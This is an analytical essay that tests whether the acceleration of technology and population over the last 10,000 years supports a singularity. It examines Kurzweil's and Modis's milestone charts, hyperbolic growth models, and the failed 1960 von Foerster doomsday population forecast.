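# Does the acceleration of technological progress over the last 10,000 years support a singularity?

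## The argument from accelerating progress, and what "singularity" means

A technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technical progress becomes so fast, or produces something so new, that human life cannot continue in its familiar form. One of the oldest arguments for expecting a singularity uses only historical evidence. Progress has been speeding up for about 10,000 years, and the trend seems to lead to such a point.

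Technological progress has clearly accelerated. Writing and the wheel came several thousand years after farming began. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) contrasts this with the 66 years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the moon landing, both of which many people lived to see. Population growth has accelerated too. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, population grew by an average of 0.04 percent a year, or one doubling in about 1,700 years, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). The doubling from a quarter of a billion people to half a billion took nearly seven centuries and ended in the 1500s. The doubling from 2.5 to 5 billion took 37 years and ended in 1987. World output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, according to estimates Roodman compiled for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *Modeling the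 Human Trajectory* (2020).

### From acceleration to a singularity

The inference has three steps:

1. Technological progress has accelerated over roughly the last 10,000 years.
2. The acceleration will continue.
3. Continued acceleration ends in a singularity.

Almost nobody disputes that technology changes faster now than it did in 5000 BCE, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call steady growth a recent historical anomaly. The dispute is about how growth sped up. It may have accelerated continuously, or it may have jumped twice, with farming and with industry, and stayed roughly steady otherwise. Continuous acceleration would suggest a single cause that may still be at work, whereas two jumps are too few to extrapolate from easily. The early data are too poor to make it easy to choose between these patterns. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard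 Jones, whose population figures many scholars use, joking that they occasionally pulled their estimates for the earliest periods "out of the sky."

Forecasts that the acceleration will continue have failed before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". He later expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. World population shows how a long acceleration can end without catastrophe. Its growth rate peaked at about 2.2 percent a year in the early 1960s and has halved since, as women in most of the world came to have fewer children. A defender of the forecast can answer that output has slowed less than population. Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and he thinks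 nobody can be sure whether this one is different.

Even if the acceleration continues, a singularity does not necessarily follow, because some quantities grow faster and faster forever without becoming infinite. Most people who use the word "singularity" do not mean that anything becomes infinite.

### The word and its three meanings

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in the form we know. The sentence is Ulam's summary, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own words. It follows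 a remark about how human interests may change and how people may one day lose their curiosity about science. Ulam does not mention a date, a curve or thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. If either man meant the phrase technically, it suggests unpredictability more than speed.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made the word "singularity" famous and changed its meaning. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that von Neumann, by contrast, appeared to be thinking of normal progress.

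Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term, including the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow down. He complains that writers conflate these meanings, and that some readers dismiss the whole subject because they think "singularity" means a literal infinity.

Three of the meanings matter most for the argument from history. A mathematical singularity is the date at which a formula fitted to data goes to infinity. A growth explosion is a very large but finite rise in the world economy's growth rate. Open Philanthropy used a benchmark of 20 to 30 percent growth a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Vinge's singularity is the change that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Evidence for one of these is not by itself evidence for the others.

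A mathematical singularity is a property of the formula. Whether anything happens in the world around the date of the singularity depends on how long the formula keeps fitting, and hardly anyone expects it to fit all the way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, suggests treating the singularity as physicists treat infinities in their models, as a sign that some neglected factor must take over before that point. The formula doesn't identify that factor. It might be a shortage. When Roodman's model included natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. Sometimes the infinity comes only from the choice of measure. Ord imagines an AI system whose average time between failures goes to infinity on a certain date, while the share of answers it gets right rises only to 100 percent.

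A growth explosion doesn't require infinite output. If world output went from growing 3 percent a year to growing 30 percent, and stayed there, it would double every 2.6 years instead of every 23. The world economy would be almost fourteen times larger after a decade, but output would still be finite at every date. A large rise in growth also doesn't require a new kind of mind. The Industrial Revolution involved only human intelligence, and it raised world growth from near zero to over two percent a year, as Trammell and Korinek note in an earlier version of their survey.

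Vinge's singularity does not depend on accelerating progress. Sandberg describes a simple model in which machine intelligence improves by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. The machines start far behind but eventually overtake humans. Proving whether progress has accelerated over the last 10,000 years would therefore not settle whether such machines are coming.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

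Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. Output per person in the United States has come close to this, growing by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*), which means a doubling about every 41 years. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Logistic growth starts out almost exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve.

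The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and reach about 2 after 50 years. The exponential one doubles every 50 years, the logistic one has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic one equals 100/(100 − t), where t is time in years.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 100 |
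| 100 | 4 | 3.9 | infinite |
| 200 | 16 | 14 | none |
| 500 | 1,024 | 91 | none |

The three curves are hard to tell apart from the first 50 years of data alone. In year 25 the exponential and logistic values are both 1.41 and the hyperbolic value is 1.33, a gap well inside the uncertainty of any ancient population estimate. Later the hyperbolic values grow much faster than the others, and in year 100 the formula divides by zero. The exponential value is large in year 500 but finite, as it is in every later year. Exponential growth therefore never reaches a singularity, although writers on the subject often talk as if it did (Vinge himself wrote of "an exponential runaway"). An exponential curve has no special date, because any stretch of it looks like any other stretch of the same length once the vertical axis is rescaled.

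The general formula for hyperbolic growth is y = K/(T − t)^k. Here T is the date of the mathematical singularity, and K and k are positive constants. For y to double, (T − t)^k has to fall by half, which happens when the time left, T − t, has shrunk by a factor of 2^(1/k). This gives the rule

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × (T − t).

The bracket contains only the constant k, so the doubling time is always the same share of the time left before T. That share is half when k is 1 and about 29 percent when k is 2. Roodman writes the growth rate as proportional to y^B, where B measures how strongly growth responds to size, and k is 1/B. Growth is exponential if B is zero, and the curve has a singularity if B is positive. His preferred estimate for world output since 10,000 BCE is a B of 0.55, which makes each doubling time about 32 percent of the time left.

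Under this rule, reaching infinity would require ever-shorter doublings. With k at 1 and 100 years to go, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, and the next 12.5. After ten doublings, 36 days remain. After twenty, 50 minutes remain, and the next doubling takes 25 minutes. People need time to build things and adopt them, so a real economy must stop following the curve long before that. Ord shows that when each round of improvement helps produce the next, a finite gain per round, however large, leads to a singularity only if the time per round shrinks toward zero fast enough.

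The rule also provides a rough test, because doubling times must keep falling on a hyperbolic path. World population's doubling times have not kept falling. The doubling that ended in 1987 took 37 years, and United Nations projections imply that doubling times will be back to about a century by the 2080s.

Growth can also accelerate forever without the growing quantity becoming infinite at any date. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent, and so on, which eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite. The same is true of double exponentials, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Roodman points out that the economist Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology produces curves of that type. Rising growth rates are therefore not enough to establish even a mathematical singularity, because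 whether one occurs depends on how the rates rise.

Logistic growth poses a different problem, because its ceiling barely affects the early data. In the table, the logistic quantity stays within 3 percent of the exponential one for the first century. The forecaster Theodore Modis has long argued that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popularizer of the singularity, mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. Fitting an S-curve does not settle such a question either. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to stabilize at around 72 percent, but use in the United States has since reached about 92 percent. Hyperbolic growth can also flatten, but if its ceiling is high enough, the formula may hold through an enormous rise before it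 fails, and that rise could be a growth explosion.

### Why 10,000 years, and what to measure

The usual window starts around 10,000 BCE, partly because farming began at about that time and partly because usable population estimates do too. Our World in Data's long-run population series starts in 10,000 BCE and relies on HYDE, a database of historical estimates, for the years before 1800. Roodman prefers the same starting point because the numbers for earlier periods are especially conjectural. The choice matters to the argument because stone tools go back about 3.4 million years, so the window covers less than half of one percent of the history of technology, and it is the part in which progress sped up.

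Economists treat technology as knowledge, such as how to make a phone rather than the phone itself, and nobody can count that directly. Researchers instead use proxies such as dated lists of inventions, archaeological finds, population, output and productivity. Population is a reasonable proxy as long as most people live near subsistence, because better farming then mainly increases the number of people and hardly raises their incomes. It stops being one when richer families no longer have more children. World output avoids this problem, and Roodman considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. For the early millennia, however, output is hardly independent of population. His figure for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year.

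The choice of scale also matters, because the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether technology has "accelerated" can therefore depend on the units, unless the units are meaningful in themselves, as numbers of people are and, less clearly, sums of money. A singularity would still appear after this particular change of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. The problem is worst for lists of inventions, because whoever compiles one has to decide what counts as a single step.

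## Lists of milestones in history

A dated list of turning points looks like a simple test for acceleration. If the gaps between comparable events shrink toward the present, progress has sped up. Ray Kurzweil has used such lists to argue that a singularity is coming, and Theodore Modis has used much the same data to argue that change is about to slow down.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

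In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and thinks both accelerate for the same reasons. Each stage yields more capable methods, which help create the next stage, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. People also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and Kurzweil thinks this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, eventually exhausts its potential, but a new one replaces it and exponential growth continues.

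His best example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers built in the 20th century and found five paradigms in succession: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil makes the same claim about technology as a whole. He wrote that the overall rate of progress was doubling about every decade, so the 21st century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. By the same measure, the 20th century contained about 25. The 20,000 figure follows from counting each decade at its final rate, so that the ten decades contribute 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800.

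Progress in general, unlike computer speed, has no unit, so it is less clear what is doubling. Kurzweil supports the claim that the pace of progress doubles each decade partly with comparisons, for example that the first twenty years of the 20th century brought more advancement than the whole of the 19th. Output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7 percent a year, with no such doubling, though it measures technology only indirectly. The feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration either, since each new step may also be harder than the last. To show that the pace of technology in general has risen, Kurzweil needs to count paradigm shifts, which requires a list of them.

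### How a milestone plot is made

The list behind one of his best-known charts came from *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002). Modis collected 302 dates from thirteen lists. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, a set of events from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and 25 milestones that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied on request. The thirteenth list was Modis's own. He sorted the dates into time bins that grow wider further into the past, choosing the widths so that each bin caught one cluster of dates. The peaks of these clusters became 28 "canonical" milestones, from the big bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

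Modis then measured how much each milestone had changed the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumed that all the canonical milestones are equally important. The change is then inversely proportional to the gap that follows, so the calculation uses only the milestones' dates. For example, a milestone followed by a 50-year gap counts as twenty times as much change as one followed by a 1,000-year gap.

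Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* plots the time from each milestone to the next against the milestone's age. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from billions of years between the earliest milestones to decades between the latest.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar series at about the same time, without knowing of Modis's work. His list has about twenty "biospheric revolutions", beginning with the origin of life four billion years ago and ending with the information revolution around 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He found that each phase was shorter than the one before by an average factor of 2.67.

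Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analyzed both series with one method. He converted every gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became 0.01 milestones a year, and looked for the hyperbolic curve that fitted best. With y as the number of milestones per year and t as the calendar year, the results were:

- Modis's list: y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003
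- Panov's list: y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01

The exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev drops them. The formula then gives about one milestone per century at 200 years before the singularity date, one per millennium at 2,000 years before, and one per billion years at two billion years before. Each curve accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates. Korotayev was also struck that a formula for world population published in 1960 has the same shape and almost the same singularity date.

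Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but Korotayev's analysis shows that the curve in Kurzweil's own chart is hyperbolic. In Korotayev's formula, the rate doubles whenever the time left before the singularity halves. A doubling that began in 1801 would have taken 114 years, while one that began in 2001 would take 14, close to Kurzweil's figure of a decade.

Korotayev reads 2027 or 2029 as a turning point after which the pace of technological change falls, and he does not expect an enormous acceleration around then. He believes the slowdown began decades ago, partly because world population left its own hyperbolic path in the early 1970s. If Modis's 1995 Internet milestone is the starting point, the formula predicts further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Such a forecast is hard to refute, because a sympathetic compiler could probably find a candidate for each of those years.

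### Why almost any list gives a straight line

Suppose someone compiling a list of milestones picks four events from every tenfold span of time before the present: four from between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, four from between 1,000 and 100 years ago, and so on. If the events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is 10^(1/4), or about 1.78, times as old as the next. An event from A years ago is then followed by one from A/1.78 years ago, a gap of about 0.44A years.

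| Age of event (years) | Years until next event | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,377 | 44% |
| 5,623 | 2,461 | 44% |
| 3,162 | 1,384 | 44% |
| 1,778 | 778 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 438 | 44% |
| 100 | 44 | 44% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 44% |

In base-10 logarithms, log(gap) = log(age) − 0.36, which is a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. This line appears whatever the actual pace of invention. If an equally important invention arrived every ten years, there would be 90 between 1,000 and 100 years ago, and 900 between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago. A compiler who kept four from each span would still produce a chart that seemed to show acceleration, even though the pace never changed.

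The example also reproduces Korotayev's formula. Dividing one by the gap gives a rate of 2.28/age, compared with the constants of 2.054 and 1.886 that he found. The singularity falls on the date from which the compiler measured the ages. A constant of exactly 2 would mean that each event is half as old as the one before it, and the real lists are close to this pattern. In the version of Modis's list that Korotayev used, the gap after each milestone except the last is between a third and three-quarters of the milestone's age.

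The close fit therefore means little, because the ages and gaps on the list both vary by a factor of more than 100 million. Over that range, the fit would typically still exceed 99 percent even if the gaps missed the line by up to a factor of two.

The singularity date is weaker still, because it depends almost entirely on the last few entries. Moving the date from 2000 to 2029 lengthens the time between Modis's ancient Greek milestone and the singularity by about 1 percent, but the time from his 1950 milestone by 58 percent. Different methods also give different dates for the same list. Korotayev reports that Panov's own calculation put the singularity in 2004. In a 2001 paper, the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko obtained 1981 from another series. All these dates lie within a few decades of when the analyst was working, as we would expect if the pattern came from looking back from the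 present.

The chart in Kurzweil's book stopped about 30 years before the book was published. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to August 2005, by which time paradigm-breaking inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that someone drawing the same chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

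Kurzweil (2006) answered both of them in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because a line can be projected forward only if the time axis is linear, and wrote that the chart's only purpose was to show that acceleration had occurred. He is right that an axis of years before the present cannot show the future. But his answer means the milestone chart is not evidence for any date, so his forecast of a singularity in 2045 has to rest on trends in computing. His answer also does not address the selection problem, because in the ten-year example above, the chart would show past acceleration where there was none.

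In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) arranged history in intervals that halve as they approach 2040, starting with the spread of modern humans about 41,000 years before that date. He then cast doubt on his own list, warning that his wish to see the singularity (he was born in 1963) might have led him to notice the patterns that suited him. He suggested that a historian in 1525 could have used European printing (around 1444), Columbus's voyage (48 years later) and the Reformation (about 24 years after that) to predict that history would converge around 1540. He added that people and societies may give about the same amount of memory to each successively longer stretch of the past. The historian is imaginary, so the example shows only that the mistake would have been easy to make.

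### What went into the lists

Compilers of these lists divide recent history more finely than the distant past. One of Modis's milestones, at 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion of animal life with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. His sources spread these over roughly 200 million years. For the 20th century, he has one milestone for radio, electricity, cars and airplanes, and another fifty years later for nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor. A compiler in the distant future might well merge the two.

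A list's format can determine the spacing of its milestones. One second of Sagan's calendar year stands for about 475 years, and his entries for the last 5,000 years are 400 to 500 years apart. Modis noticed this and suggested that Sagan had simply reported what happened in each second. Taken alone, that part of the calendar would suggest that civilization has advanced at a constant pace. Modis's bins widen into the past, which makes progress appear to accelerate.

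The dates also differ between lists. One of the thirteen lists dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, while others date it to between 5,000 and 6,300 years ago. A difference that large is hardly visible on a chart that spans billions of years, but it is about three times as long as the period since farming began.

The thirteen lists were not all made independently. Modis supplied the precise dates for Sagan's list, the museum's and Boyer's. The Sagan and Boyer lists both place the first humans at 2.6 million years ago and the widespread use of stone tools at 1.7 million, but this agreement is not independent confirmation, because he dated both. In a later chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admitted that the other lists had heavily influenced both his own choices and the dates he gave Boyer's events. He also disclosed that one source was a biology professor's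 class assignment, posted on the Internet.

The lists are weakest for the most recent period. Apart from Modis's own list, only Sagan's covered the 20th century, and Modis considered it unreliable for that period. He included his own list partly to fill this gap, and some of the canonical milestones of the last hundred years are based on only one entry. These few points largely determine the singularity date, and they also determine whether acceleration seems to be continuing or ending.

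Korotayev shares some of these worries and says he has many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their events. He says he began to take the lists seriously only when two independent ones gave nearly the same equation. Modis worked in Geneva from English-language sources, Panov worked in Moscow mostly from Russian ones, and they had no source in common. But the two lists match only loosely between 400 million and 150,000 years ago.

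This is a good answer to the charge that one man's taste produced the curve, but not to the charge that everybody remembers the recent past in more detail, because both men were looking back from about the year 2000. The loose match between their events even counts somewhat against Korotayev, because if different sets of events give the same curve, the curve may come from the way people select events. Schmidhuber raised the same objection to Kurzweil's use of lists by many historians, who were all contemporaries.

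Forgetting seems to matter less for the very largest events of the last 10,000 years, since archaeologists would probably have noticed a second change as large as farming. But only eight of Modis's milestones fall in that period. Their spacing measures the pace of change only if a cluster around 1,440 years ago, containing the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests, was as important as the Industrial Revolution, and it is hard to see how anyone would test that.

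In an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, Modis wrote that people are more aware of recent events and that fewer old ones stand out in collective memory. He added, "This by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones." Technology may still have accelerated, but the evidence for that has to come from things people can count without first deciding what was important.

### Modis's S-curve and its forecasts

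Despite that concession, Modis still uses milestones to forecast. He plots the change per milestone against the milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date, and compares two curves. In the first, change grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, so each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the last, and infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. This "exponential" fit therefore leads to a mathematical singularity, despite its name. The second curve is the growth rate of a logistic curve, which is bell-shaped. It rises almost exponentially, peaks and falls, so milestones eventually become rarer.

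In 2002 the logistic version fitted slightly better, and Modis gave it a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent for the exponential. Both fits were acceptable by ordinary statistical standards. He preferred the logistic partly on common-sense grounds, because the exponential implied that people alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that could ever take place. But the logistic peaked around 1990, and its symmetry led Modis to the strange conclusion that the universe was about halfway through its life.

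His forecasts have changed over the years:

| Year of publication | Next milestones on the exponential fit | Next milestone on the logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | about 2013 | about 2038 |
| 2012 | 2009, 2015, 2018 | 2033 |
| 2020 | 2008, 2015, 2018 | about 2033 |
| 2025 | none given | 2050–2052, after AI in 2023 |
| 2026 | none given | about 2050 |

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of the 2002 paper, Modis (2020) reported that the milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. He took this as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary. His conclusion depends on his judgment of what counts as a milestone. In the 2012 chapter, he mentioned an acquaintance who thought Facebook belonged on the list, and he wondered whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years. Another compiler could have counted the smartphone or the advances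 in neural networks around 2012.

The 2012 version of the exponential forecast predicted a new milestone every six days by 2022 and an infinite amount of change less than a year later. That curve has failed, because no choice of milestones could make those predictions true. Its failure doesn't rule out slower kinds of acceleration or a hyperbolic curve with a later date.

The logistic forecast was somewhat closer than the exponential one. In 2020, Modis expected the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. Measured from 1995, the gap was 28 years, compared with 38 in the logistic fit and 14 in the 2012 exponential fit. After adding AI and refitting the curve, Modis moved the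 next milestone to 2050–2052.

The 2025 paper covers only human history, starting with the control of fire 700,000 years ago, and reduces 128 dates to 14 milestones. Its main sources are Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list, a list by Modis and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT that Modis checked and edited. ChatGPT learned from human writing, so it probably shares the human bias toward recent events. Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, but reports specific suggestions from only four scientists, two of them laureates. The bins are still wider for earlier periods, and Modis still assumes that all the milestones are equally important. He does not estimate systematic errors.

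Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, illustrates the expected decline in complexity with cream mixing into coffee. Disorder increases throughout, but the mixture is complicated only in the middle, while the cream is swirling, and becomes simple to describe again once it is uniform. Modis suggests that society may be near a similar peak, and that a cluster of advances around 2050, perhaps in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, will add less complexity than AI. He calls the milestone method a heuristic and leaves open whether acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. The analogy explains how complexity could fall, but gives no reason to think that society is now at the middle of the process.

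His milestones don't show a decline either. In the 2026 list, the last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so by his own measure change has never been faster. He can calculate the change for only the first thirteen milestones, because the value for AI depends on when the next milestone comes. The fitted curve peaks after those thirteen, at milestone 13.71, so the downward half of the bell comes entirely from the formula he chose. AI would count as less change than the Internet only if more than 28 years passed before the next milestone, so his method cannot detect a slowdown before 2051.

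## World population: the 1960 forecast and its test in 2026

Population data avoid the main weakness of milestone lists, which is that someone has to decide which events were important. They also go back further than any other proxy for technology. In 1960 three engineers used them to forecast a mathematical singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### A coalition against nature

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply quickly until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off along a logistic curve. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) used game theory to argue that a species able to communicate may behave differently. Animals that communicate poorly compete, and one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss, but people can form coalitions. If these grow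 to include everyone, humanity becomes like a single player whose only opponent is nature. Each additional person may then strengthen the coalition, so growth per head rises with numbers. Von Foerster and his colleagues mentioned the growth of cities and mass communication as evidence, but they measured neither.

Let N be the number of people and a the growth rate per head, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. Von Foerster and colleagues let a rise with population:

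a = a₀N^(1/k), so that dN/dt = aN = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. The solution is the hyperbolic formula given earlier, with N in place of y:

N = K/(T − t)^k

The constant K equals (k/a₀)^k, and they called the singularity date T "doomsday".

A literature search turned up 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Von Foerster and colleagues discarded any that looked like copies of one another, though their sources included encyclopedias and almanacs, which seldom make estimates of their own. The best fit gave these values:

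- T = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = 179 billion ± 14 billion
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical (root-mean-square) gap between the curve and the data was about 7 percent. Because k is so close to 1, the percentage growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, and the formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left.

The exact date was partly a joke. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The fitted date, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but its margin of five and a half years either way was too wide to single out a day. The 1960 paper also includes a playful backward calculation that puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

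### How the formula failed

In 1993, 33.87 years were left until the forecast date of 2026.87. Raising 33.87 to the power 0.990 gives 32.7, and dividing 179 billion by 32.7 gives a predicted population of 5.47 billion. The actual population was about 5.6 billion. For 2020, with 6.87 years left, the same calculation gives 26.6 billion, but the world had fewer than 8 billion people.

The table extends the comparison in both directions. The economist Michael Kremer compiled the estimates up to 1980 for *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), a paper discussed below. The later estimates are from the United Nations.

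| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1750 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1993 | 5.47 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

The 7 percent error therefore depends on the estimates available in 1960. Compared with Kremer's series, the formula's population figures are 44 percent too low for the year 1 and 29 percent too low for the year 1000.

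The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. This is true of the population totals, but it overstates the formula's accuracy. Real population was 8 to 13 percent above the curve between 1960 and 1980, and the two lines crossed in roughly 1993. Their growth rates diverged much earlier. Under the formula, annual growth should have risen from 1.6 percent in the 1960s to 2.4 percent in the 1980s, but in Kremer's figures it fell from 2.0 to 1.8 percent. A total can stay close to an accelerating curve for twenty years or more after its growth rate stops rising, because a lower growth rate takes time to change the total much.

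Doubling times show the forecast's failure more clearly. Equation 8 in the paper gives the doubling time for hyperbolic growth. With k at 0.990, it is 0.503 times the number of years left until the forecast date. (The digitized text of the paper has 0.445, which does not follow from the equation.) The population of 1960 should therefore have doubled in 34 years, that of 2016 in five and a half years, and that of January 2026 in about five months. The 1960 population actually took almost 39 years to double, and it has not doubled again.

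### November 2026

The world had about 8.3 billion people on November 13, 2026, according to the United Nations figure in DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The forecast was wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If T is 2032, the late end of its range, and the other constants stay the same, the formula still gives 33 billion people for November 2026. Many governments now worry about too few births. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis suggesting that world fertility has probably fallen below the level at which each generation replaces itself.

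*Science* marked the anniversary with a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Luis Rocha, a researcher whom von Foerster had supported early in his career, replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha credits Birchenall with recovering the 1960 paper's modeling innovation, its successful predictions and its eventual failure, but thinks he missed the humor. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster never believed in the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to regulate population. In Rocha's account, the larger lesson was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts.

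The paper supports only part of this. It forecasts that population will approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". It also proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population constant by reducing the average family to just above two children. But von Foerster and colleagues wrote that humanity should build this mechanism, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. They did not predict that births would fall without it.

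Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated that a constant population would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The world birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. In most countries it fell without the heavy taxes on large families that the paper listed as a possible measure. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a fair criticism of the equation, which has no term for how many children parents want.

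Von Foerster's equation had matched about 2,000 years of population estimates, but growth stopped accelerating within a few years of publication. The good fit over a long period did not keep the forecast accurate when one of the causes of growth changed. This failure does not refute the coalition argument, because a larger population may still produce more ideas after births stop rising.

### Kremer's million years

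Von Foerster and colleagues chose their equation without an economic theory. Kremer supplied one, in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. In its simplest form, this theory also makes the growth rate of population proportional to its size. To test it, he compiled a series that starts with 125,000 people a million years ago, when *Homo erectus* already made tools, and ends with 5.3 billion in 1990. He then compared the growth rate in each interval with the population at the start of that interval.

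Across Kremer's 37 intervals, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, close to the 0.56 implied by the 1960 formula. Population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as a proportional relationship requires. The result hardly changed when Kremer excluded data from before 200 BCE. But using only 11 evenly spaced observations roughly doubled the slope, to 1.11, and moved the line clearly away from the origin.

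The 92 percent depends heavily on the last two centuries, when population and growth were both far higher than before. Earlier periods fit the line badly. Between 1000 and 500 BCE, population in Kremer's series grew by 0.139 percent a year, more than five times what the line predicts for a world of 50 million people. Growth was not that fast again until the 11th century, when the world had about 265 million people. Population therefore rose more than fivefold over roughly 2,000 years without any lasting rise in its growth rate. Kremer can reasonably attribute some of the later pauses to disasters such as the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, but a relationship that disasters can obscure for so long is a weak basis for dating a singularity.

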